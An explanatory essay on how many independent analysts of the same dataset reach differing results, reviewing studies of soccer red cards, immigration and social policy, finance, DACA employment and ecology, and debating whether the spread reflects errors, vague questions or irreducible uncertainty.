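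Frequencies are easier to interpret in an analysis ensemble. If 20 of 29 analysts find a significant effect, another analyst recruited in the same way has roughly a 69% chance of finding one too. But the chance that the effect is real could be higher or lower than that.

### Seventy-three teams and one hypothesis

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) make the boldest claim for this kind of uncertainty. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test a long-standing social science hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 mostly rich countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. Six survey questions covered the government's role in areas such as pensions, health care and jobs. The teams also had data on immigration as a stock (the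 share of immigrants in the population) and as a flow (the net change in that share).

Breznau and colleagues tried to remove the usual reasons for biased analysis. Every team that finished became a coauthor regardless of its results, and each submitted a plan before running its models. The participants were also experienced, and 83% had taught data analysis.

Seventy-one teams produced 1,253 models, no two identical. With each team given equal weight, about 25% of the estimates were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and 58% were not significantly different from zero. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for the two immigration measures, which made 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged it untestable with the data in 12. The organizers let each team decide what counted as support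 or rejection, so some of this disagreement is over definitions.

They then tried to explain the variation. From the code and a survey of the participants, they identified 166 features of the models and teams, and used the 107 that occurred in at least three teams as candidate predictors of the results. Research design choices explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Researchers' expertise and beliefs explained at most 1.2%, although a later analysis reported a link between the analysts' politics and their results. 95.2% of the variance remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues concluded that "idiosyncratic uncertainty is a fundamental feature of the scientific process".

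The 95.2% does not establish that. With only 87 cases at the team level, the regression could hold few predictors at once, and the preferred version had 18. It also could not use the 59 features found in only one or two teams' analyses. In the same paper, the organizers simulated a multiverse of 2,304 models and regressed the estimates on 23 decisions, which explained just over 16% of the variance. Because a computer generated those models, they involved no unrecorded judgments, so the other 84% must reflect features that the regression omitted or combinations of choices whose joint effect it missed. A large unexplained share among the real teams could arise in the same way.

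Most of the variance also lies within teams. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the headline figure mixes differences between teams with differences among one team's own models, which researchers report routinely. Most teams submitted at least 12 models, one for each pairing of the six questions with the two immigration measures. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that differences between teams made up 11.2% of the variance, which they did not consider trivial. A nonstandard error should capture only this between-team part, but it is awkward to calculate here. Holzmeister and colleagues left the study out of their comparison because it was unclear which estimate should represent each team. The regression did better on the between-team variance, but still left 82.4% of it unexplained.

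### How large the differences were

The unexplained share of the variation also doesn't measure how large the total variation was. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, found that 90% of the estimates lay between −0.037 and 0.037, meaning that a one-unit rise in immigration went with a change in policy support of less than 4% of a standard deviation in either direction. The conventional threshold for a "small" effect is more than five times as large.

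The verdicts differed so much because the survey had tens of thousands of respondents. In a dataset that large, an estimate very close to zero can be statistically significant, so two teams with almost the same estimate may reach different verdicts. Mathur and colleagues added that some of the remaining spread is ordinary sampling error, which each team's confidence interval already covers. After removing that error by meta-analysis, they estimated that 90% of the underlying effects lay within ±0.014.

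That last figure is probably too small, because standard meta-analysis removes too much variance when teams use largely the same respondents, as these did. The same thing happened with the soccer estimates. A more cautious estimate puts the range of underlying effects somewhere between ±0.014 and ±0.037, which is narrow either way.

Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) accepted the main point in *Reply to Mathur et al* and wrote that they should have paid greater attention to effect sizes, but they warned against dismissing small effects automatically. They also pointed out that the teams had relied on significance. The share of a team's results that were significant was by far the best predictor of its conclusion and explained 25% of the variation. If each team had published separately, about a quarter of the headlines would have been that immigration undermines support for social policy.

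The exchange weakens the claim of massive variation but gives a good reason to report the spread, provided it is in the units of the effect. A range of −0.04 to 0.04 would have shown readers that nearly all the analyses put the effect close to zero. The count of significant results instead made it seem that the teams had found nothing in common.

### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Supporters of this view often say that research cannot eliminate the spread. The economist Matt Clancy, for example, takes many-analysts studies to show that some uncertainty cannot be resolved even in the best circumstances. Claims like this can mean that more data would not remove the spread, that better methods would not, or that the question has no single answer, and each of these needs different evidence.

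**More data would not remove the spread.** This is the easiest claim to support, because $\tau$ excludes sampling error by definition. The argument by Wagenmakers and colleagues requires only this sense of uncertainty. More records of deaths and hospital admissions would have narrowed each team's interval for R, but they would not have brought the nine estimates together if the estimates differed because of the teams' assumptions.

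Steegen et al. do not need even this much. If fertility has no effect on religiosity, the estimates from all 120 of their analyses would approach zero as the sample grew, and the disagreement would disappear. Their argument is about how fragile a result is in the data researchers actually have.

**The spread may mean that the question has no single answer.** Anyone who regards every defensible result as equally true, and not just as a candidate for the truth, must interpret the spread this way. This interpretation does not fit the COVID-19 example, because R had one value in a given population on a given day and the teams were uncertain what it was. It fits the immigration hypothesis better, since "support for social policy" could refer to pensions or to jobs, and immigration might affect support for each differently.

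The leading advocates of many-analysts studies do not go this far. In guidance included in *Metascience from the Psychologist's Perspective* (2022), Aczél and a large panel of experts wrote that no method could yet derive a single result that integrates all the uncertain decisions, but they considered finding such a method a promising area of research. Sarafoglou, who cowrote the article on the nine COVID-19 estimates, later worked on single-dataset meta-analysis. Reporting the spread and looking for one best estimate are compatible if the analysts are all uncertain about the same quantity.

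**Better methods would not remove it.** Breznau and colleagues rely on this meaning when they call idiosyncratic uncertainty fundamental. Their evidence is that skilled, well-motivated teams still disagreed, and that teams with more expertise disagreed no less. But this shows only that expertise, as they measured it, did not reduce disagreement under a loosely worded hypothesis and with the methods the teams happened to use. Clancy's claim is weaker than it sounds, because he blames current research methods and allows that they may catch up.

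For the fertility study, Rohrer and colleagues suggest following women until their next period to estimate ovulation more precisely, treating fertility as a continuous quantity, and removing the ambiguous option from the question about relationships. Each change would settle a choice that the multiverse analysis had left open. The equivalent for the immigration study would be to state the hypothesis and the estimand more exactly before the teams begin. Breznau and Rinke agree that future many-analysts studies should test how far this reduces the spread, and they concede that researchers still lack the evidence to say whether it would.

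## The case that much of the spread is error or different questions

Researchers who pool the 29 soccer estimates and those who report their spread both accept the estimates as given. A third group would first check whether the teams were answering the same question and whether each analysis was a valid way to answer it.

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl made this case in 2021 by going back to the soccer data. From the teams' reports they identified at least four readings of the question. Some teams took it literally, as a comparison of red-card rates between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, which needs no control variables. Most took it as a question about discrimination, meaning whether referees treat two players differently when only their skin tone differs. To answer that, an analyst has to hold constant other reasons for a difference, such as playing in defense,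 where red cards are more common. Other teams wanted to best explain who gets red cards overall and chose their controls by how well the model fitted. Still others felt free to experiment because so many teams were taking part, and deliberately used unorthodox methods.

A control that helps answer one of these questions can bias the answer to another. A player who is sent off can't score for the rest of the match and misses at least the next one, so red cards reduce goals. Adding goals may therefore improve a model that predicts red cards. But controlling for a consequence of the outcome biases the estimated effect of skin tone, so an analysis of discrimination should leave goals out.

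### What remained of the spread

Auspurg and Brüderl could not sort all 29 teams by question, because most teams never stated one in their reports. They chose the discrimination question and ran their own multiverse. For each of age, height and weight, they left the variable out, entered it as a straight line or entered it as a curve. They left position out or coded it in 5 or 12 categories. They included the player's club, his league's country or neither, and included or omitted the share of matches won. Combining these options gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 486 logistic regressions.

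The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the teams' 1.31, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the teams. Auspurg and Brüderl concluded that a precise question and explicit causal reasoning give consistent results. They also cited an independent reanalysis by Young and Stewart, which tried many more functional forms and found a similar distribution.

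The drop in standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.06 exaggerates the effect of asking a clear question. Two extreme estimates produce most of the 0.45, and the standard deviation among the other 27 teams is about 0.18. The 486 models also share one pair of authors, one prepared dataset and one type of regression, so their spread leaves out coding errors and differences in data preparation, as Auspurg and Brüderl acknowledge. They give a fairer comparison in a footnote, where the ten teams that had definitely asked about discrimination have a median estimate of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Going from 0.18 to 0.10 still removes about two-thirds of the variance, which is a lot, but Auspurg and Brüderl picked those ten teams after the results were public.

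It is less clear that the spread came from analysts answering different questions. One of the 486 models has no controls, so its estimate is an answer to the literal question about red-card rates, and it lies in the same narrow range as the rest. In these data, the literal question and the discrimination question therefore have similar answers. Most of the narrowing probably came from removing analyses that Auspurg and Brüderl considered mistaken or eccentric, such as those that controlled for goals, so it is better evidence for error than for different questions.

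Settling the question made the analyses agree on the size of the difference, but it did not reduce their disagreement over statistical significance. Of the 486 estimates, 68% were significant, compared with 69% of the teams' results.

Consistent results can also share an error. Auspurg and Brüderl took a model with an odds ratio of 1.29 and a p-value of 0.019, and calculated that an unrecorded variable could make the result nonsignificant if it had a correlation of just 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards. Exact minutes on the pitch might be such a variable, and they thought it very likely that better data would show no racial bias. The calculation doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the estimate loses significance after falling by only about a sixth on the log scale, from 1.29 to roughly 1.24, which leaves most of the difference in place. But their warning about consistency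 is sound, because no team had data on minutes played. Any bias from that source would move all the estimates together, and their spread would not reveal it.

### Three requirements for a many-analysts study

In *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* (2024), Auspurg and Brüderl say that the organizers of future many-analysts studies should identify the source of the variation, give analysts incentives like those of ordinary research, and combine the results in a proper meta-analysis. They argue that some recent studies failed to do this and so made science look less credible than it is.

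The soccer reanalysis leads to the first requirement. LMU Munich's *New Publication*, a summary from the authors' own institute, explains that differences between results are not always a sign of problematic uncertainty, so the organizers should define which kind they are studying. The organizers of the immigration study didn't do this, and Engzell pointed out that it tested several hypotheses, because the teams could choose among measures of both policy support and immigration, and could compare countries with each other or follow each one over time. He thought it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. The immigration study set out to replicate an earlier published study, which had itself reported 174 estimates, some negative, some positive and some indistinguishable from zero.

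The requirement about incentives is harder to judge. Some teams in the soccer study admitted to using methods they considered flawed because they were short of time or their computers overheated, and many said they would never have submitted their analysis to a journal. Peer review would have stopped some of this work. But ordinary incentives also include the pressure to find something publishable, which Breznau and colleagues deliberately removed by promising authorship whatever the result. A study that restored ordinary incentives would better reflect published research, though not necessarily what careful analysts can learn from a dataset.

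The meta-analysis has to account for the shared data. According to LMU Munich's summary, someone should also double-check all data processing and analysis. Organizers could do this by hand or, increasingly, with automated audits.

### When a second analysis is informative

Medical researchers routinely apply the same idea when they add sensitivity analyses to check whether a result depends on a particular assumption. In *Many analyses*, the statistician Tim Morris, writing as tpmorris, gives three conditions that a sensitivity analysis must meet. First, it must target the same estimand as the main analysis. Second, it must be able to give a different answer. Third, there must be some doubt about which analysis to believe if the two disagree. He notes that many-analysts studies don't necessarily meet the first or third condition.

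For the soccer teams, the first condition rules out comparing a team that measured raw red-card rates with one that measured discrimination, even if their numbers are close. The second condition makes some apparent differences in method uninformative. A player gets a red card in about 4 of every 1,000 games, and for events that rare, odds and probabilities are almost equal. A logistic regression on individual games and a Poisson regression of red cards per game should therefore give nearly the same ratio if they use the same players and controls. At that frequency, an odds ratio of 1.31 corresponds to a rate ratio of about 1.308.

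Teams 4 and 14, which had the same estimate but very different intervals, fail the third condition. Team 4 ignored the fact that the same players appear repeatedly in the data, so few people who know how the data are organized would trust its interval. The difference between the two intervals therefore comes from a mistake and doesn't measure how uncertain the answer is.

Sabine Hoffmann, a statistician at the same workshop as Morris, suggested a different standard, possibly just to provoke discussion. She would judge the variation among all results that would lead to the same headline, such as "skin tone affects red cards", whatever their estimands. This makes sense for people who read only headlines and want to know how much to trust them. Morris was not persuaded, and considers it dishonest to describe differences between estimands as differences between analyses. Both could be right about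 different uses of the spread. The variation among results that share a headline shows how reliable a loosely worded claim is, while a confidence interval or range has to refer to one quantity.

### Which specifications belong in a multiverse

Multiverse analysis has had criteria for including specifications almost from the start. In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) asked for specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant, and they kept these criteria in the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020. In the soccer study, a model that controls for goals is not theoretically justified if the question is discrimination, because the theory gives a reason to leave goals out. Team 4's model is not statistically valid. Including both a logistic and a Poisson version of the same model would probably be redundant, since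 it would count one result twice.

These rules still admit many analyses. Morris remarks that an analysis can be quite silly without being invalid. Simonsohn and colleagues also wanted to exclude specifications that are "unambiguously inferior" to others. According to *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021), Simonsohn's group did not examine in depth what makes one specification better than another. Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore divide choices into three types.

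- **Equivalent choices.** The options measure the same thing about equally well, estimate the same effect and have similar precision. In a simulated study of 300 people, three common rules for excluding outliers left between 283 and 289 of them, so it hardly mattered which rule a researcher used. Only choices like this should generate the specifications of a single multiverse.
- **Non-equivalent choices.** One option is better for reasons known in advance. In Orben and Przybylski's study of technology and well-being, one questionnaire had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that 80% of the variance in its scores was signal. A single item from it would have a reliability of about 0.14. The multiverse nevertheless included more than 15,000 measures made from single items or partial sets of items, and noisy measures like these tend to hide associations.
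- **Uncertain choices.** The options may well give different answers, but nobody can yet tell which is right. Suppose a researcher wants to know the direct effect of inflammation on depression and has also measured fatigue. If inflammation causes fatigue and fatigue causes depression, the analysis should control for fatigue. If depression causes fatigue, it should not. Del Giudice and Gangestad would run a separate multiverse for each possibility.

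Getting one such choice wrong can dominate the whole multiverse. Suppose that inflammation raises depression by 0.20 standard deviations, and that fatigue is a consequence of both, equal to 0.3 times inflammation plus 0.6 times depression plus noise, with every variable scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Fatigue then has a correlation of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.42 with inflammation and 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.66 with depression. A regression that controls for fatigue gives the effect of inflammation as

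$$\frac{0.20 - 0.42 \times 0.66}{1 - 0.42^2} \approx -0.09$$

The estimate now has the wrong sign. Among equally tired people, those with less inflammation tend to be more depressed, because something else must have made them tired. More data would not help, since the regression approaches this wrong value as the sample grows.

Now suppose that the correct specifications differ only in equivalent choices and have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.02 around 0.20. A researcher adds fatigue to a share $p$ of the specifications, which moves each of those estimates by $b = -0.29$. The variance of the whole multiverse becomes

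$$s^2 + p(1-p)\,b^2$$

If half of the specifications include fatigue, the standard deviation rises from 0.02 to about 0.15 and the average falls from 0.20 to about 0.05. The direct effect is no less certain than before. The extra spread depends on what share of the specifications the researcher listed are wrong. If a quarter of them included fatigue instead of half, the standard deviation would be 0.13.

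If the researcher doesn't know whether fatigue is a cause or a consequence, the extra uncertainty is real, but the combined multiverse still describes it badly. The direct effect is 0.20 under one causal theory and −0.09 under the other. Neither theory supports the average of 0.05, so the researcher should report both values and the assumption behind each.

The simulated study that the outlier example comes from followed the same pattern with more choices. The true direct effect was 0.20. When Del Giudice and Gangestad combined every measure of inflammation, set of controls and outlier rule, they got 1,216 specifications, with a median effect of 0.01 and a range from −0.16 to 0.25. Sorting the choices by type left two multiverses of six specifications each. In one, which treated fatigue as a consequence, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.16, a little below the true effect because the measures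 of inflammation were imperfect. In the other, they ranged from −0.04 to 0.01.

### Who decides what is valid

Del Giudice and Gangestad knew which of the two small multiverses was right because they had generated the data. Researchers with real data usually don't know. Rohrer and colleagues expect uncertain choices to be common in social science, where the causal model is often in doubt. They warn that every researcher may end up with a different multiverse. In the worst case, researchers could decide which analyses are equivalent after seeing which support their preferred result.

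In a very large multiverse analysis of political science research, including studies of what determines public social spending, Ganslmeier and Vlandas found that results varied widely. Auspurg reanalyzed their work and, according to Rohrer and colleagues, found that many of the models were unjustified for any one clear estimand and that those models produced much of the variation. LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025) reports her conclusion that "a few thoughtful models" are preferable to billions of regressions.

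In *Reply to Auspurg*, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered that scholars regularly disagree about theory, measurement and statistical assumptions, so narrowing the models to the justified ones risks assuming away the uncertainty that the analysis was supposed to explore. In the Social Policy Association's *Taking stock of welfare state determinants*, they say that their models combined reasonable and widely used choices, and that they repeated the analysis without specifications that had omitted variables or overly correlated controls. A widely used choice can still be wrong, since a whole field can share a bad habit, but readers of that field's papers will meet results that depend on it.

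Deciding what to exclude is itself an analytic choice, and the spread depends heavily on it. In the soccer data, the standard deviation across all 29 teams is more than seven times that across Auspurg and Brüderl's own models.

Experts disagree about whether to control for a player's club, and the teams analyzing the soccer data had already argued about it. Auspurg and Brüderl saw a reason to do so, because clubs differ in style of play, and a reason not to, because top clubs may select players who avoid red cards. They ran models with and without the control. It was the most influential choice in their multiverse, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average, and their range would have been even narrower without it.

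LMU Munich's summary of the 2024 article points out that in a many-analysts study, one or a few authors no longer decide which choices are defensible. Organizers lose this advantage if they discard every analysis they disagree with, because they are then making that decision themselves. As a compromise, other analysts can judge each analysis, as in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, where peers rated the statistical appropriateness of the reanalyses. Ideally, the reviewers would not see the estimates, so that they could not reject an analysis for its result.

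It also helps to separate demonstrable errors from contested judgments, because the organizers can fix or remove the errors and still report the results with and without the contested choices. Anyone can check from Team 4's code that its standard error ignores the repeated players, and correcting it requires no view about soccer or discrimination, but deciding whether to control for club requires one.

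### What this means for an average and for a range

A pooled estimate needs a shared estimand, which Bartoš and colleagues assume in their method. Without one, the average depends on how many analysts chose each question. Auspurg and Brüderl also doubt that averaging is the right remedy for observational research in general, because it doesn't remove mistakes that most analyses share. They would rather improve each analysis, or have the researchers work out the best analysis together.

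How much bad analyses distort an average depends on how many there are and where they fall. Pruning barely moved the soccer median, from 1.31 to 1.28 or 1.33, because the unusual estimates were few and fell on both sides of it. In the simulated study of inflammation, where half the specifications controlled for fatigue, pruning moved the median from 0.15 to 0.01. An organizer can't tell from the pooled estimate alone whether bad analyses have shifted it.

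Bad analyses affect a reported range more than a pooled estimate, since even a few can widen the range. For the soccer data, the critique removes much of the spread but leaves the central estimate almost unchanged. Anyone who reports a range should therefore state the estimand, correct the demonstrable errors and give separate ranges where analysts answered different questions. How much this narrows the range has to be measured, and experiments that fix the question or the data cleaning in advance can do so more directly than reanalyses done afterwards.

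The spread of the original answers is still useful for documenting how researchers approach a dataset. Rohrer and colleagues say that, for this purpose, differing estimands are a finding rather than a flaw. A language model predicting what the 29 teams analyzing the soccer data will report should expect some of them to misread the question or use a strange method. But if it is estimating how large the racial difference is, it should not widen its range to account for those teams' answers.

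## How much of the spread can be removed

If much of the spread in a many-analysts study comes from errors and vague questions, organizers should be able to shrink it by correcting the errors and making the question more precise. If it comes from the nature of data analysis, it should remain after both changes. Two large studies, one in finance and one in economics, changed the analysts' working conditions partway through and measured the spread before and after. Two others, one in ecology and one across the social sciences, tested whether outlying results come from weaker or more unusual analyses.

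### Four stages of a finance study

Menkveld (2021) and eight other coordinators gave 164 research teams the same 720 million trade records from 17 years of trading in futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large euro-area companies. Each team tested six hypotheses about trends in this market. Some were abstract, such as whether the market had become more efficient, so teams first had to decide how to measure efficiency. Others required fewer decisions, such as whether clients' share of trading volume had changed, because the data identified client trades. For each hypothesis, the teams reported an average percentage change per year and its standard error.

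The study had four stages, which ran from January to June 2021:

- **Stage 1.** Teams worked in secrecy and submitted a short paper with their code.
- **Stage 2.** Each team received comments from two anonymous evaluators and could revise its results.
- **Stage 3.** Every team received the five papers that the evaluators had scored highest, without the authors' names, and could revise again.
- **Stage 4.** Teams gave final estimates, which no longer had to come from their own code. A team could simply adopt the result of one of the five papers.

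The first results on market efficiency had a standard deviation of 5,817.5 percentage points, almost all of it due to one team that reported an increase of 74,491% a year. The coordinators therefore also replaced values beyond the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the values at those percentiles (winsorizing). This reduced the standard deviation to 20.6 points, compared with an average standard error of 13.2. About 24% of teams found a significant decline in efficiency and 8.5% a significant increase.

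By Stage 4, the standard deviation had fallen by 53.5% in the winsorized results but by only 8.5% in the raw ones, because the teams with the most extreme results mostly kept them. The coordinators later switched to the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, which outliers barely affect. Menkveld (2022) reports in *Nonstandard Errors II* that feedback cut this range by almost 50%. O'Donovan's (2026) discussion slides, *AI "Errors"*, report a 47% fall in this range and a 68% fall in the width of the middle 80% of the estimates. According to the 2021 paper, each stage generally reduced the spread.

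### Correction or conformity

Halving the spread is impressive if the teams corrected mistakes, but much less so if they copied each other. From Stage 3 on, every team had the same five papers. Suppose each team moved a share $\lambda$ of the way from its own estimate $y_k$ toward a common value $m$ suggested by those papers:

$$y_k' = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \lambda m$$

The spread then shrinks by the share $\lambda$, whatever $m$ is. With $\lambda = 0.47$, the interquartile range falls by 47% even if the five papers are wrong. For example, suppose the true change is −5% a year, the teams' estimates are centered on it, and the five papers suggest −9%. The teams' estimates would then be centered on about −6.9%, with just over half their original spread.

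The middle 80% of the distribution narrowed more than the middle half did, whereas a uniform pull like this would have shrunk every part in the same proportion. The biggest changes were therefore among teams that had started moderately far from the center. Those teams may have found mistakes or just realized they were in a minority. The most extreme teams, which had the best reason to look for mistakes, mostly stayed where they were.

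Stage 1, before any feedback, provides some evidence that there were mistakes to correct. An outside agency scored how well each team's code reproduced its results, from 0 to 100. According to Menkveld, a score one standard deviation higher (about 44 points) was associated with a 25.0% smaller interquartile range, and a one-standard-deviation increase in evaluators' ratings of the papers with a 33.3% smaller one. The ratings are weaker evidence because the evaluators saw each team's results and may have marked a paper down for an odd one. The reproducibility scores don't have this problem, so at least some of the spread probably came from careless work.

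Credentials did not consistently predict a smaller spread. The spread was 19.4% smaller among teams with an associate or full professor, but larger among teams with a stronger record of top publications. Even among the nine teams that scored high on every measure of quality, some found a significant increase where others found a significant decrease.

These findings about quality depended on how the coordinators chose to measure dispersion. Their preregistered plan used the variance, and with it they found only weak links between dispersion and quality. *Nonstandard Errors*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, used a different measure for the same 164 teams and reports that the spread was smaller for more reproducible and higher-rated research.

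The finance study can't fully distinguish teams correcting errors from teams conforming to one another, because it had no comparison group that revised its work without feedback and nobody knows the true trend in market efficiency. Repeating the four stages on simulated data with a known effect would show whether the teams were converging on the right answer. Either way, the Stage 4 results are no longer independent, so the Stage 1 results are a better guide to what a new team would find.

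### Fixing the research design, then the data

Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, came closer to isolating the causes with an experiment in which 146 research teams did the same task three times, with less freedom each time. The teams used data from a large US government survey for 2006 to 2016 to estimate how Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), a US program that gave work permits to some immigrants who had arrived illegally as children, affected those immigrants' probability of working full-time.

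In Task 1 the teams could choose almost everything. In Task 2 the organizers specified which people counted as affected by the program and which formed the comparison group, and asked the teams to compare how employment had changed in each. Task 3 kept this design and supplied a dataset the organizers had cleaned. The table leaves out one team that misunderstood the task. Effects are in percentage points, and the weighted figures give more weight to estimates with small standard errors.

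| | Task 1: free choice | Task 2: design fixed | Task 3: design and data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range, weighted | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Interquartile range, unweighted | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation, unweighted | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median estimate, unweighted | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Median sample size | 179,960 | 25,414 | 17,382 |

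Asking teams to use a common design in Task 2 did not reduce the spread, but many teams did not follow the design. A team that followed the instructions should have ended up with about the same sample as in Task 3, roughly 17,400 people. At least three-quarters of the teams had more than that, and a few had millions. The Task 2 estimates also had two peaks, one close to the typical Task 1 result and one close to the typical Task 3 result. Task 2 therefore shows the effect of asking for a common design, but provides little evidence about whether analysts would agree more if they all used one.

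Giving teams clean data reduced the interquartile range by about two-fifths from Task 2. This is good evidence for the critics who blame errors, because the instructions had already specified who belonged in the sample. Teams could still reasonably differ on a few choices, such as how to group levels of education, but most of the differences in sample size must have come from misreading the instructions or misapplying them. Since so many trained economists made mistakes at this step, the instructions may also have been hard to follow.

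The standard deviation, however, did not fall. Even in Task 3, where everyone used the same file, the estimates ranged from −81 to +65 percentage points. A work-permit program could hardly have reduced full-time work by 81 points, so estimates like this are probably mistakes or figures copied from the wrong line of the output. The organizers took the results from a survey of the teams and did not check them against the code. They had recruited enough teams to detect a modest fall in variance under their original assumptions. But with outliers this large, the variance depends mostly on a few teams, and its change was not statistically significant.

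### Agreement by instruction

The drop in the interquartile range is also not a direct measure of how much of the original spread was error. Let $D$ be the research design a team picks, $\mu_D$ the average effect found by teams with that design, and $\tau_D$ the heterogeneity among them. The between-analyst heterogeneity $\tau$ then has two parts:

$$\tau^2 = \operatorname{E}_D\big[\tau_D^2\big] + \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mu_D\big)$$

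When organizers impose one design and the teams follow it, the spread caused by differences in design disappears, even if the organizers chose badly. If experts are unsure which comparison group is best, fixing the group removes their disagreement without making anyone better informed.

The median estimate suggests that this happened to some extent. It was 5.0 points in Task 3, about the same as the 75th percentile of the Task 1 estimates. By specifying the groups and cleaning the data, the organizers moved the median by two points, more than they reduced the interquartile range. Some of the change may have come from correcting errors. But Task 2 also restricted the ages of the people counted as affected, so the teams were no longer estimating quite the same thing as in Task 1.

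Restricting the sample also increased sampling error. In Task 1, the interquartile range of the estimates matched that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, about four times the median standard error. By Task 3, the equivalent standard deviation was 2.0 points, only slightly more than the median standard error of 1.8. The spread across analysts had become much smaller relative to sampling error, mainly because sampling error had more than doubled.

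Huntington-Klein and colleagues also randomly assigned two-thirds of the researchers to review each other's work in pairs after each task. Review had no effect on the estimates. This feedback was weaker than in the finance study, because each researcher heard from only one other participant and most chose not to revise. Still, this is the only randomized test of criticism among these studies, and its result makes it more likely that some of the convergence in finance came from showing everyone the same five papers.

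Researchers' backgrounds and experience didn't explain their results either. A researcher's estimate in one task poorly predicted their estimate in the next. The only significant correlation was between Tasks 1 and 2, and it was below 0.2. If researchers consistently favored high or low estimates, that correlation should have been stronger, although the outliers make it hard to measure.

### Outlying results in ecology

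Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, recruited 174 teams to analyze one of two unpublished ecology datasets. The first came from an experiment in which researchers moved blue tit chicks between nests to enlarge some broods and shrink others, and the question was how much competition with siblings affects a chick's growth. The second covered plants in 351 plots in Victoria, Australia, and the question was how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings.

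The 141 usable estimates for blue tits were clearly negative on average, so chicks with more siblings grew less. But the estimates ranged almost continuously from strongly negative to around zero, and a few were significantly positive. The 85 estimates for eucalyptus averaged close to zero. About a third were significantly positive or negative, and a few were very far from the rest.

Volunteer reviewers rated the analyses on their methods, not their results. If poor methods caused most of the spread, analyses with low ratings should have been farther from the average, but Gould and colleagues found no strong relationship. They also found no strong relationship between an analysis's distance from the average and how unusual its set of variables was, or whether it included random effects, such as a separate baseline for each nest. Ratings did predict the spread in the finance study, but the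 evaluators there had seen the results, which may explain at least part of the difference between the two studies.

The ecology results rule out only the explanation that outlying estimates come mostly from analyses that reviewers would recognize as poor. Quality could still make a difference. If most teams make the same mistake, the best analyses will be the outliers, with estimates far from the average but closer to the truth. A single variable can also change the answer, as fatigue did in the inflammation example, yet have little effect on an overall measure of how unusual the set of variables is.

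The blue tit question was also less precise than it looks, because growth could mean either a chick's weight or the length of its lower leg, and the dataset had both. Even when an experiment determines who gets which treatment, analysts still have to choose which outcome to use.

### One hundred published claims

Organizers may choose datasets for many-analysts studies because they expect disagreement. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* addresses this by using a stratified random sample of published work. Its 457 reanalysts completed 504 reanalyses of 100 claims. The organizers compared results using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and converted other statistics to it where they could.

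Of the reanalyses that could be compared with an original effect size, 34% were within 0.05 of it and 57% were within 0.20. Of all the reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

The results again have a tight center and long tails. Of the reanalyses, 34% were within 0.05 of the original and 57% were within 0.20. If the differences followed a single normal distribution with 34% within 0.05, about 92% would be within 0.20. Some claims are also more fragile than others. All five reanalysts agreed with the original on 34% of claims, compared with the roughly 22% expected if each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing.

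These percentages measure how far the reanalyses were from the published result, not how much the reanalysts disagreed with each other. The median original effect was 0.43, while the median reanalysis effect was 0.35. If the original researchers tended to pick favorable analyses, the reanalysts could all agree with each other and still get a different result from the original. The reanalysts had also read the original papers, which may have made their choices more like the published analysis, or led some of them to try something new.

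The Max Planck Institute's press release *Large-scale study finds conclusions often diverge* (2026) states, on weak evidence, that the discrepancies were not due to a lack of expertise. The reanalysts rated their own expertise, mostly highly, which leaves few beginners for comparison. Peer evaluators rated some of the analyses, and the highest-rated were no more likely to support the original claim than those with middling ratings. But the evaluators judged descriptions of the methods and did not check whether the code carried them out correctly, and coding errors of this kind were a major source of disagreement in the economics study.

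The type of study made more difference. All the reanalysts reached the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, but for less than a third of the observational studies. Individual reanalyses supported the original claim 13 percentage points more often for experiments. Randomly assigning people to conditions removes many choices about what to control for, so we would expect this difference if forks cause the spread. The comparison is only suggestive, because experimenters and observational researchers also tend to study different questions. Experiments still left plenty of disagreement, as the blue tit data also show.

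### What remains of "irreducible"

The next table compares the interventions in the finance and economics studies. A minus sign means the spread fell. For economics, the ranges in the second column cover the weighted and unweighted figures.

| Intervention | Interquartile range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Finance: all feedback stages | −47% | −8.5% raw, −53.5% winsorized |
| Economics: fixing the design | +16% to +29% | +5% |
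| Economics: then supplying clean data | −37% to −40% | +1% |
| Economics: both steps together | −23% to −27% | +6% |

Organizers removed between a quarter and a half of the spread in the middle of the distribution. They had much less success with the extreme estimates, which are the most likely to be wrong. Neither feedback nor a shared dataset reliably removes gross mistakes, so organizers would probably do better to check the code behind every outlying result.

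The claim that more data would not remove the spread is well supported. The finance teams had 720 million trades to analyze and still disagreed about whether the market had become more or less efficient. Reanalyses of the 100 published claims were no more likely to match the original result when the sample was large than when it was small.

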